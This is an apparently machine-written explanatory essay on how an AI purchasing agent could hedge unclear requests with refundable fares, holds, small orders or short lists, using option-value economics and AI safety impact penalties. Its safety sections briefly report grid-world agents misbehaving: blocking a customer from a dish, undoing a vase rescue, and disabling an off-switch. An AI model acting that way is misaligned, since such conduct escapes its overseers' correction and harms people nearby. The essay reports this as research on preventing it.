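# How an AI agent should buy when the request is unclear: refundable choices, holds, small orders and short lists

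## Unclear purchase requests and four ways to hedge them

An AI purchasing agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that looks for, compares and pays for goods or services on a person's behalf. People instruct these agents in everyday language and, as they would with a human assistant, leave out things they care about. For example, a user might write, "Book me a flight to Chicago for Thursday's conference," without saying whether to arrive the night before, which of the city's two main airports they prefer, or whether they will bring a suitcase. The agent has to settle these questions before it can buy a ticket.

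Suppose the agent's best guess is a Wednesday evening flight into O'Hare with cabin baggage only. The airline sells that seat for $300 non-refundable or $360 refundable, and the $60 difference is the *refund premium*. For $15, the airline will instead hold the $300 fare for three days. The chance that the user would not want what the agent chose, called the *rejection chance* or p, is 20%. These numbers are made up. A real agent would have to estimate p, and might estimate it badly.

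If the agent buys the $300 ticket and has guessed wrong, the user can lose the whole fare and still needs a flight to Chicago. The dispute is over how much money or user time an agent should spend to make that outcome less likely or less costly.

### What makes a request underspecified

An *underspecified request* is an instruction that several purchases would satisfy as worded, though the user would accept only some of them. For example, dozens of tickets might satisfy a request to get to Chicago by Thursday. If the user would gladly take any of them, the request is clear enough, however short it is, because the agent can't choose wrongly.

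*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines an underspecified request slightly differently, as one whose wording and available context together don't determine a single intended course of action. Read strictly, that would include nearly every purchase, since users rarely specify every detail, such as a seat row. For purchasing, it seems more useful to count only the missing details that the user would mind the agent getting wrong.

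Their account of context is helpful, though. They treat ambiguity as a property of language, where a phrase can have more than one meaning. Underspecification depends on both the request and the other information the agent has, so the same sentence can be underspecified for one agent and clear for another. An agent that finds a dinner near Midway airport on Wednesday at eight in the user's calendar has much less to guess about. So nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a request needs a hedge.

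She and her colleagues also distinguish a misreading from a plain error. An agent that books Denver when the user asked for Chicago has made a plain error, because it filled in a detail that the request doesn't support. A misreading is harder to spot because the action fits the words of the request. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue tickets. Paying is one possible meaning of "handle", but choosing it is a large assumption. They think the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do with them.

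The gaps in a request also differ in whether the missing fact is about the user or the world. Facts about the user include whether they would rather sleep at home and take the 6 a.m. flight, and how much they dislike checking a bag. Facts about the world include when the conference opens, how far the venue is from each airport, and whether the fare will go up tomorrow. An agent can look up the opening time. It can only estimate tomorrow's fare, and asking the user would not help, since the user does not know either. The user can state a preference, but the agent cannot find it by searching unless the user has left some trace of it, for example in past bookings.

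In practice, the two kinds of gap overlap. Whether the user wants to arrive on Wednesday probably depends on whether the first session starts at eight in the morning or two in the afternoon, so an agent that checks the programme first may have less to ask. In an example from Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini, Google's AI assistant, asked about wattage and colour before it bought a USB-C charger. Only the user can say which colour they prefer, but the right wattage depends mostly on the user's device, and an agent with access to old receipts might have worked it out.

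Sometimes even the user does not yet know what the agent needs to know, perhaps because they are waiting to hear whether colleagues are meeting on Wednesday night. Asking them today would not help, so the agent has more reason to choose an option that leaves the decision open for a few days.

### The four hedges and what each one needs

A *hedge* is a choice that accepts a disadvantage now to reduce the loss if the agent has misread the user. A purchasing agent can hedge by buying something refundable, placing a hold, ordering a small amount or showing the user a short list. Each works only under a condition the agent does not fully control.

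With the refundable fare, the agent books the flight it guesses the user wants and can still cancel it. If the user wanted a different flight, the airline returns the $360 and the agent tries again, provided someone notices the mistake while cancellation is still possible. A user who does not open the confirmation until Wednesday afternoon may notice the wrong airport only on the way to the flight. The share of unwanted purchases that are cancelled or returned in time is the *undo rate*, written a. If a is zero, the extra $60 is wasted. Even when the refund succeeds, the better flight may have sold out in the meantime, and the replacement may cost more than it would have on the first day.

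A *hold* reserves an item or a price for a limited time, free or for a fee, before full payment. In the flight case it costs $15, a quarter of the refund premium, and a user who says no on the second day loses only that. A hold helps only if the agent gets an answer before it expires. If the user stays silent for three days, the fee is gone and the agent faces the same choice as before, perhaps at a higher fare. A three-day hold is also of little use to someone who writes on Tuesday about a Wednesday flight. When the missing fact is about the world rather than the user's wishes, the answer need not come from the user. For example, the organisers may publish the programme on the second day, and the agent can then decide by itself.

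Small orders suit goods that can be bought in parts. A flight hardly can, though the agent could buy the outbound leg and leave the return until the user knows when the conference ends. Office coffee is a better case. If the user names neither the roast nor the amount, the agent can buy one bag instead of a case, so a wrong guess wastes only one bag. The hedge depends on a second order, which someone has to place while the seller still has the item, and the buyer may pay a higher unit price and a second delivery charge. It fails when the user needs the full quantity at once, as with chairs for a party on Saturday, and it can fail when the two lots have to match, as with wallpaper. *AI shopping assistants*, a guide for retailers from the payments company Stripe, lists household supplies, printer ink, pet food and coffee as natural purchases for agents because people buy them repeatedly. Since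 the user would reorder such goods anyway, a small first order has little disadvantage.

A *short list* is a few selected options that the agent shows the user for a final choice. Here it might contain the Wednesday evening flight to O'Hare, a similar one to Midway and the early flight on Thursday. The agent pays no fee for it, but the list takes up the user's attention, and the fare may rise before the user reads the message. The list also has to include an acceptable option and show the differences that matter. If it gives times and prices but leaves out the airports, the user may pick a flight to the wrong airport.

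An agent can combine these hedges. For example, it could pay $15 to hold the O'Hare flight and send the short list at the same time. The hold would protect the fare while the user reads, and the list would prompt the user to answer so that the hold isn't wasted.

### Reversible choices and conservative choices

"Playing safe" here covers two different properties. A choice is *reversible* if someone can undo it later with little expense or trouble, and *conservative* if it stays close to what most people in the user's position would accept.

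The ordinary $300 ticket to O'Hare on Wednesday evening is conservative, since most conference travellers would accept it, but the purchase is final. If the agent instead booked a refundable ticket to Milwaukee, about 90 miles north of Chicago, the choice would be reversible because the user could get the money back, but few people who ask for a flight to Chicago would want it.

In the example, a conservative choice lowers p, the chance that the user rejects the purchase. A reversible choice doesn't change p but reduces the loss from a rejection, provided that someone acts in time. If an agent considered only reversibility, it could book one eccentric flight after another and leave the user to cancel them. Considering only how conservative a choice is would serve most people well, but the occasional user who really did want Milwaukee would be unable to undo the purchase. A refundable ticket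 to O'Hare is both conservative and reversible, and the $60 pays for that combination.

She and her colleagues emphasize the first property because they think misreadings do the most harm when the resulting action is irreversible. They suggest that the agent ask or defer the action. They do not consider buying in a form that the user can undo, an option that is often available for purchases but not for sent emails.

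### What agents buy on their own in late 2026

Most large consumer services let an agent prepare a purchase but require the user's approval to complete it. Gemini asks for confirmation before it clicks "Buy", and the user can set a hard spending cap beforehand, Newsroom America reported in November. Gemini has more freedom when no payment is involved. At a Google executive's request, it phoned two car dealerships and booked a service appointment, which is similar to a free hold on a mechanic's time.

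OpenAI's rule is at least as strict. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system for the company's agents that requires a security check for every purchase and is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). On Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, an agent working in a web browser can place an order once the buyer has confirmed it (Southern, September 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*).

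Amazon goes further for one kind of purchase. A user can tell its shopping assistant to buy a particular pair of headphones when the price falls by 30%, and the assistant then completes the order with the default payment method, according to Amazon. The user ticks a box in advance and has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, which tested the feature. The assistant has to guess very little about what the user wants, because the user has already chosen the product and the price, and it only has to watch for the price to fall.

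An approval step is in effect a short list with one entry. It does not make the request clearer, and it catches a wrong guess only if the user checks the detail that is wrong. Someone who checks only the total and the card may well approve a flight to the wrong airport. Approval may also become rarer. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will in time delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa's planned guardrails for agents include spending limits and approved merchants as well as required approval steps. A $400 cap would keep the agent from buying a first-class seat, but not from buying a ticket under $400 to the wrong airport.

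There are no standards for who is liable when an agent buys something the user did not intend, according to an industry panel speaker quoted in Kahn's (2026) *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*. Some sellers ban agents altogether. United Airlines announced on November 11, 2026 that it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The hypothetical booking therefore has to be with an airline that allows agents.

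### Five views of what the agent should do

There are five main views on whether the agent should pay the extra $60, pay the $15, send the user some options or just buy the $300 ticket. The economic view is that refunds, holds and small orders are worth buying when the value of being able to decide later (the *option value*) exceeds their price. One view from AI safety favours reversible choices, because an agent may be wrong about the user in ways it cannot estimate. Another safety view recommends limited optimization, in which the agent deliberately chooses something ordinary and good enough instead of the option that scores highest on its own measure, because that measure may be mistaken. Advocates of asking the user, or of offering a short list, point out that an answer can remove the uncertainty that a refund only insures against. The fifth view is that the agent should buy its best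 guess, since users would pay for hedging on every purchase but suffer from a wrong guess only on some.

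## The economic case for refunds, holds and small orders

In economic terms, the right to undo a purchase is a good with a price. For the Chicago flight, that price is the extra $60 for a refundable ticket. Whether the right is worth $60 depends on how likely the user is to need it and how much it would save them if they do. An agent that reasons this way has no general preference for reversible purchases.

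### Option value in land, factories and flights

Economists developed the idea of option value for decisions much larger than buying a plane ticket. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wrote about the development of natural land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, wrote about a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Removing the road later would not bring back an old forest. Analysts often replaced the uncertain future benefits of such a project with their average, and recommended building if the average was favorable. Henry proved that this shortcut leads planners to choose irreversible projects more often than they should, even if they don't mind risk.

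Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having used the shortcut too, and gives a two-period version of the problem. This year a planner either develops a piece of land for good or leaves it alone. By next year the planner will have learned how much the land is worth wild and how much it is worth developed. If it is still wild, the planner can choose whichever has turned out better. If it isn't, there is nothing left to choose. The option value is

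option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A is next year's benefit from wild land, B is next year's benefit from developed land, and E[ ] is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing today on the averages alone. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who waits can always make the choice that looked best beforehand.

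Investment economists derived the same quantity in a different way. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest the output is worth $1,100, so building today earns the firm $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, it earns $386 in today's money. The $86 difference is the value of being able to decide later, since half the time the firm avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth only $550.

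In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat option value as the value of being able to postpone a decision. Environmental economists treat it as the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. Fisher shows that the two quantities are formally the same. Both descriptions are right, because a firm benefits from postponing only if it learns something in the meantime and can still change its decision.

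According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeping a choice open has economic value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An agent can check a purchase against these conditions. If the seller accepts free returns at any time, the purchase is reversible and there is no reason to pay for a hold. If the user won't look at the booking before the flight, nobody learns anything and paying for flexibility achieves nothing.

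The flight meets all three conditions. Suppose the airline sells only the $300 non-refundable ticket. An agent that buys today spends $360 on average, because one time in five the user rejects the flight and the agent has to buy another. An agent that could wait for the user's answer at no charge, with no change in fares, would spend $300, so the option value of waiting is $60. If the airline also sells the refundable ticket, the agent's best purchase today costs $348 on average, and the option value falls to $48.

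Keeping options open is not always worthwhile for an agent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answer a critic who thought option value could be negative. They argue that he confused it with the net benefit of leaving land undeveloped, which can be negative because the benefits of developing at once may exceed the option value. The same confusion is easy to make about refunds, because being able to cancel never hurts the user, even though paying $60 for that ability may.

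They also agree with the critic that option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not an extra input to it. If a purchasing agent has already worked out what each ticket costs when the user says yes and when the user says no, those figures include the benefit of flexibility. Adding a bonus for "keeping options open" would count that benefit twice and make the agent overpay.

In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales it would lose by waiting a year outweigh the loss it might avoid. For many everyday purchases, too, waiting is worse than risking a mistake. A user who asks for a charging cable may well mind a day without a charged phone more than losing perhaps $9 to a wrong guess.

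### When the refundable ticket pays

Let R be the refundable price, N the non-refundable price and p the rejection chance. The *credit share*, s, is the fraction of N that the buyer recovers after cancelling, for example as airline credit. Assume for now that someone catches every mistake in time, so the undo rate is one.

If the user keeps the flight, the refundable ticket has cost R − N more than necessary. That happens with probability 1 − p. If the user rejects the flight, the non-refundable ticket loses (1 − s)N, and that happens with probability p. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average when

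p × (1 − s)N > (1 − p) × (R − N)

which rearranges to

p > (R − N)/(R − sN).

With R = $360, N = $300 and no credit, the threshold is 60/360, or 16.7%. The agent's estimated chance of rejection is 20%, so the refundable ticket is worth the extra $60. If the airline returns 80% of the fare as credit, the threshold rises to 60/120, or 50%, and the agent should buy the cheaper ticket unless rejection is more likely than not. But credit counts only if the user will spend it, so s is close to zero for someone who flies with that airline once in ten years, whatever credit it offers.

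The two tickets have similar expected losses. Compared with buying the right flight for $300 from the start, the non-refundable ticket loses an average of $60 (20% of $300). The refundable ticket loses $60 in the 80% of cases in which the user keeps it, or $48 on average, so choosing it saves an average of $12. If the true chance of rejection were 10%, the average losses would be $30 and $54, and the refundable ticket would be $24 worse. To choose correctly between them, the agent must be able to tell a 10% chance of error from a 20% chance.

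Both loss figures assume that a replacement costs the same later as today. If the fare for the flight the user wanted goes up by $50 before anyone notices the mistake, each figure rises by $10, since the user needs a replacement one time in five. The threshold stays at 16.7%, because the user pays the higher fare whichever ticket the agent bought first.

Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, model a traveller who buys before knowing whether the trip will happen. If the traveller cares only about the average outcome, their equations favour the refundable ticket when p > (R − N)/R, which is the rule above with no credit. In one example, such a traveller values a trip at $500, has a 60% chance of taking it, and would pay up to $300 for a non-refundable ticket. With the mild risk aversion that they assume, the most the traveller would pay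 falls to $268. A user who would find it hard to lose $300 therefore has a reason to pay for the refund even when p is somewhat below the threshold, though most business travellers on an employer's budget probably don't.

The premium for a refundable ticket can be far more than the refund is worth to an ordinary traveller, because airlines also use it to separate customers who are sure to fly from those who may cancel. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) gives an example in which an airline sells a non-refundable ticket for $600 and a fully refundable one for $1,000. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average only if the chance of returning it is above 40%. Leisure travellers, who are certain to fly, buy the $600 ticket. Business travellers, who have an even chance of staying at home, prefer the $1,000 ticket, and those who fly pay the higher fare. An agent that is 80% sure of its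 guess has only a 20% chance of needing the refund, so at these prices it should not pay for one.

Escobari and Jindapon split the premium for a refundable ticket into two parts. In one of their examples, the non-refundable fare is $268 and the refundable fare is $800. Of the $532 gap, $232 is what refundability is worth to the traveller who buys the cheaper ticket. The other $300 is price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. The gap should narrow as departure approaches and travellers become surer of their plans, and Escobari and Jindapon found that it did on the American routes they tracked.

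So far p has covered only the agent's misreadings, but a refund also helps when the user's plans change. *Robust Pricing with Refunds* (2018) points out that people often buy airline tickets before they know the details of their trip. In one airline's booking records, *Screening with Refunds* found that passengers cancelled 12.15% of tickets, and did so more often where the cancellation fee was lower. The figure is only a rough guide to how often plans change, since people who expect to cancel may choose tickets with low fees. But suppose that one in eight correctly chosen flights goes unused because the user's plans change. Combined with the agent's 20% chance of misreading the request, that makes a 30% chance that the user won't take the flight. The expected losses are then $90 for the non-refundable ticket and $42 for the refundable one, so the case for the refundable ticket is much clearer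 than before.

The value of the right to return a purchase also varies considerably between goods. In *The Option Value of Returns*, Anderson, Hansen and Simester (2009) estimated this value using orders and returns at a mail-order clothing catalogue. In their model, customers order from a picture and a short description, find out how well the item suits them when it arrives, and then either keep it or go to the trouble and expense of posting it back. The right to return was worth an estimated average of $15.81 per purchase for women's footwear (31% of the average price), $5.00 for women's tops (20%) and $3.19 for men's tops (11%).

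The ranking follows how unsure customers were before delivery, with shoes the hardest to judge and men's tops the easiest. No customer in the data paid separately for the right to return, so Anderson and colleagues inferred the dollar values from responses to discounts. They caution that those responses may reflect more than price. The estimates still suggest that an agent shouldn't apply one rule to everything it buys, since a $6 surcharge for free returns would be worth paying on shoes but not on men's tops.

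### What a hold is worth

A hold is similar to a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. If the user answers in time, the loss is the $15 fee whether the answer is yes or no, compared with $48 for the refundable ticket and $60 for the non-refundable one.

That comparison assumes that the user answers promptly and fares stay steady. The table gives the expected loss when one or both assumptions fail, at a 20% chance of rejection. In the rows where fares rise, every fare goes up $50 before the user replies or discovers a mistake. In the rows where the user stays silent, the agent buys its best guess just before the hold ends, in whichever form is cheaper on average. All rows still assume that someone eventually catches a wrong purchase.

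| Situation | $300 non-refundable ticket | $360 refundable ticket | $15 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fares, answer in time | $60 | $48 | $15 |
| Steady fares, answer in time, 80% credit | $12 | $48 | $15 |
| Fares rise by $50, answer in time | $70 | $58 | $25 |
| Steady fares, no answer | $60 | $48 | $63 |
| Fares rise by $50, no answer | $70 | $58 | $85 |

If the user can use the credit, buying the best guess is the cheapest choice, even compared with a $15 hold. The hold is the worst of the three options when the user doesn't reply.

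The agent therefore needs to estimate how likely the user is to reply. With steady fares, the hold beats an immediate refundable purchase if the chance of a reply within three days is above about 31%. If fares are going to rise by $50, the chance has to be above 45%. Someone who has just asked for a flight is likely to meet either threshold, but someone about to go on holiday might not. The agent also has to track the hold's deadline. If fares have risen and it lets the hold lapse before buying, its best option is a refundable ticket at the new price of $410, and the expected loss grows from $85 to $113.

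Sometimes the agent can wait without a hold. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If fares are steady and seats plentiful, waiting costs nothing, so the agent should ask the user and buy nothing until it hears back. If every fare will be $50 higher by the time the user replies, waiting costs $50, which is twice the loss from a hold but slightly less than the $58 for a refundable ticket bought today. The hold protects only the flight it covers, which the user wants 80% of the time, so it is worth its $15 fee, compared with waiting, if the agent expects the fare to rise by more than $18.75.

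A free cancellation period works much like a free hold. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for AI customer-service agents, includes airline rules that let passengers cancel any booking within 24 hours. After that, economy passengers can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight or they have travel insurance that covers their reason. Under such rules, an agent could buy the $300 ticket at once, ask the user about it, and cancel within 24 hours if the answer is no. This is better than a three-day hold for $15 if the chance of a reply within the day is above 75%, assuming the user would certainly reply within three days. If the agent cancels, the refund takes five to seven business days under these rules.

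Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value, such as the value of a hold, can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. If fares stay steady, a definite answer from the user today would save $48 compared with buying the refundable ticket, so the agent should never pay more than $48 for extra time to get that answer.

### How much to order

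Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the choice is not all or nothing, as when a buyer decides how much to order. Suppose a company rents an office for a month and a user tells the agent to buy coffee for it without saying how much. The agent thinks the office will need from one to ten bags, with each number equally likely. If it orders too few, someone will have to buy the missing bags at the corner shop for $6 more each, so the cost of one bag too few (Cu) is $6. If it orders too many, the company will pass the leftovers to another office and lose $4 on each, so the cost of one bag too many (Co) is $4.

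Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide each morning how many newspapers to stock. The solution is to consider one more bag at a time. Let F be the probability that the bags already in the order will be enough. An extra bag saves Cu if the office turns out to need it, which has probability 1 − F, and wastes Co if it doesn't. The agent should add the bag as long as

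(1 − F) × Cu > F × Co, or F < Cu/(Cu + Co).

With Cu = $6 and Co = $4, the agent should order the smallest number of bags that has at least a 60% chance of being enough, which here is six. A seventh would break even on average. The refund rule has the same form, balancing the premium wasted if the guess was right against the fare lost if it was wrong.

If the seller takes back unopened bags and the only cost is $1 postage per bag, Co falls to $1. The ratio becomes 6/7, and the agent should order up to the 86th percentile, or nine bags. The expected cost of getting the quantity wrong drops from $12 to $4.20. If the agent still ordered six bags and returned the leftovers, that cost would drop only to $7.50, so much of the benefit of returns comes from being able to order more.

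Small orders therefore don't combine well with returnable goods, although both seem cautious. A small order limits waste when the buyer can't send anything back, but once returns are cheap, the main risk is running short, and a small order increases it. An agent that bought only one returnable bag would cost the office $27 on average in trips to the corner shop. But the larger order is safe only if someone sends back the spare bags. If they stay in the cupboard until the lease ends, each one loses $4 again, and the nine-bag order costs $15 on average, $3 more than the six-bag order.

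A *trial order* is a small first purchase that the agent makes to learn how much, or which kind, to buy next. The reasoning comes from Fisher and Hanemann. In their basic land example, information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. But sometimes only acting produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They accept that in such cases there is a stronger reason to take some of the irreversible action now. The temporary office is similar, since nobody will know how much coffee the staff drink, or whether they like the roast, until they have some.

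Suppose the agent orders one bag, watches how fast it goes and then orders the rest. The office needs more than one bag nine times in ten, so if a second delivery costs $5, the trial adds $4.50 in delivery on average. Losing a bulk discount of, say, 50 cents on each later bag adds another $2.25 on average. The total is $6.75, compared with $12 for ordering six bags at once. But if the seller takes returns for $1 a bag, the nine-bag order costs less than the trial, at $4.20.

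If the coffee has sold out by the time of the second order, the office has to buy everything after the first bag at the corner shop, which costs an average of $27 extra. Even with that risk, the trial is better than a single order of six non-returnable bags as long as the chance of a stock-out is below about 26%. It surely is for ordinary coffee, but it may not be for a seasonal roast or a discontinued line of chairs, which may no longer be on sale after a week-long trial.

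These figures also overstate the trial's value because they assume that one bag reveals the whole month's needs. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar objection to a model in which any amount of development, however small, reveals everything about its consequences. The right size for a trial depends on how much the buyer learns from each extra unit. One bag may be enough to show whether people like the roast, but consumption in the first week may be a poor guide to the fourth, when half the staff are travelling. And if the agent is missing a fact such as the number of people moving in, which the company will announce on Friday anyway, the trial bag adds nothing to what the agent would learn by waiting.

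## The safety case for choices that can be undone

The economic rule weighs the refund premium against the chance that the user will reject the flight, which the agent has to estimate itself. If it estimates 5%, the expected loss is $15 for the $300 ticket and $57 for the refundable one, so the agent buys the $300 ticket. But if the agent has misunderstood what kind of trip this is, the true chance may be 30%. The expected losses would then be $90 and $42, and the agent would have bought the wrong ticket despite applying the rule correctly.

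The agent uses the same beliefs about the user to choose a flight and to judge how confident to be in that choice, so one error in those beliefs can make both wrong. For this reason, some AI safety researchers favour actions that can be undone, even when the agent calculates that an irreversible one would be better.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treat designing an agent's objective as a game with several rounds. Designers give the agent an objective, see what goes wrong and correct it, and the agent tries again. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its objective afterwards doesn't help much. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue many different objectives, since broken equipment would probably make the correct one harder to achieve too. The agent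 doesn't need to know which objective is correct. A purchase can go through the same rounds. The user asks for a flight, the agent books O'Hare, and the user says it should have been Midway. If the first ticket was non-refundable, the user can't put that $300 towards the second.

An economist could reply that the agent should include its doubt about the estimate in the estimate itself. If the agent is 80% sure it understands the trip, with a 5% chance of rejection if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't, then p is 20% and the agent should already buy the refundable ticket under the ordinary rule. This works for doubts the agent can put a number on. But to estimate the chance of a mistake it hasn't thought of, the agent has to rely on the same judgement that may be at fault. The safety approach therefore adds a margin of caution that doesn't depend on that judgement. If the chance of rejection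 was really 5%, the margin wastes an average of $42 per booking.

### Relative reachability

Two methods from 2018 and 2019 express this caution as a number that the agent subtracts from its score. Both come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers tested them in tiny simulated grids before language-model agents could shop, so the methods are dated, but they show what an exact definition of "can be undone" has to specify.

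Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they use a penalty instead:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the shortcut through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. Their measure of d, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in what the agent can still bring about:

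d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach s. Averaging over all states makes the penalty depend on the size of the damage. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

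The choice of baseline matters as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anyone else from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt, where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a version of Turner and colleagues' *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

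With that baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in the sushi and vase grids and in a third, where the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. The cruder measure failed the box test with every baseline. But Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each grid, picking the value that gave the best results under the designer's true preferences. Nobody could tune a purchasing agent that way for an unclear request, because the user's true preferences are unknown.

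### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues count goals instead of states. In *attainable utility preservation*, the agent has a main objective and a set of auxiliary ones, and it pays a penalty for any change in how well it could pursue the auxiliary ones:

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary objective i if it took action a in situation s. R is the reward for the main task. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. Loosely, λ reflects how wrong the designer thinks the main objective might be.

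The auxiliary objectives don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that as few as five made the agent careful. They take this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal usually goes together with the ability to reach others.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method passed all five tests, relative reachability with its older baseline passed three, and an ordinary learning agent passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. They count gains because avoiding a shutdown makes an agent more able to pursue its goals,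 and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The full method had a perfect model of each grid, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later used the method in work on agents that gain power as a means to other ends. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) had an agent learn from experience how often it could return to an earlier position, and put it back in its previous position after a bad move. This cut falls by more than 99.8% in a simulated walk along a cliff. However, a simulation can easily reverse a bad move, while an airline is not obliged to cancel a booking for free.

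*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for choosing λ that adjusts it during use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A purchasing agent would probably need a record of the purchases users rejected to use this method. The record would also let the agent correct its estimate of p, so the safety and economic views would then disagree much less.

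### Scoring money and seats

Suppose the user has $400 and could take any of three $300 flights: Wednesday evening to O'Hare, Wednesday evening to Midway, or early Thursday. If the agent buys a non-refundable O'Hare ticket, the user has $100 left and can't afford either of the other flights. If the ticket is refundable, the agent can cancel it and book one of the others. The refundable ticket therefore scores better under relative reachability, and the agent doesn't have to estimate p.

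With $4,000, the user could buy a second ticket after the first, so all three flights stay reachable and the non-refundable ticket has no penalty. The user still loses $300 if the guess was wrong. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't count the reward lost in moving from one state to another. A designer could treat each bank balance as a separate state, but the measure weights all states equally, while users care about some losses far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but the agent would then depend again on an estimate of what people want.

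Attainable utility preservation has a similar problem. For example, an agent might have three auxiliary goals: the Midway flight, the Thursday flight, and an $800 hotel stay. Each has a value of 1 if the user can afford it and 0 otherwise. A completed booking earns a reward of 1, and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

| User's budget | Goals within reach before buying | Goals within reach after the $300 non-refundable ticket | Amount subtracted from the reward |
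|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| $1,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 |
| $4,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

It makes sense that losing $300 counts for more when the user has only $400, but it should still count for something when the user has $4,000. Adding the goal of having as much money as possible would make the loss count, but the result would then depend on how many other goals were on the list. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh the $60 premium against a completed booking. Because gains count as well as losses, the agent would also be penalized for collecting a $50 travel voucher for the user.

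Plane seats are an even harder case, because an agent that takes the last seat shuts out another traveller only if someone else would have bought it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, but no purchasing agent has such a model of an airline's sales.

The refundable ticket also resembles the vase on the conveyor belt, because the money is lost only when the cancellation deadline passes. A penalty measured only right after the purchase misses this loss. Krakovna and colleagues project what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, and add up the differences over time. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later moment, which for a ticket would have to be after the deadline.

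### Where a refund falls in the 2026 schemes

Nobody can list every state an agent might reach on the open internet, so recent schemes classify actions by type. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as looking up fares, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable. The rest are irreversible. The paper classes a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee as compensable, but a settled payment as irreversible. A refund leaves the first payment in place and adds a second one in the other direction. One purchase can therefore be compensable as a booking and irreversible as a payment.

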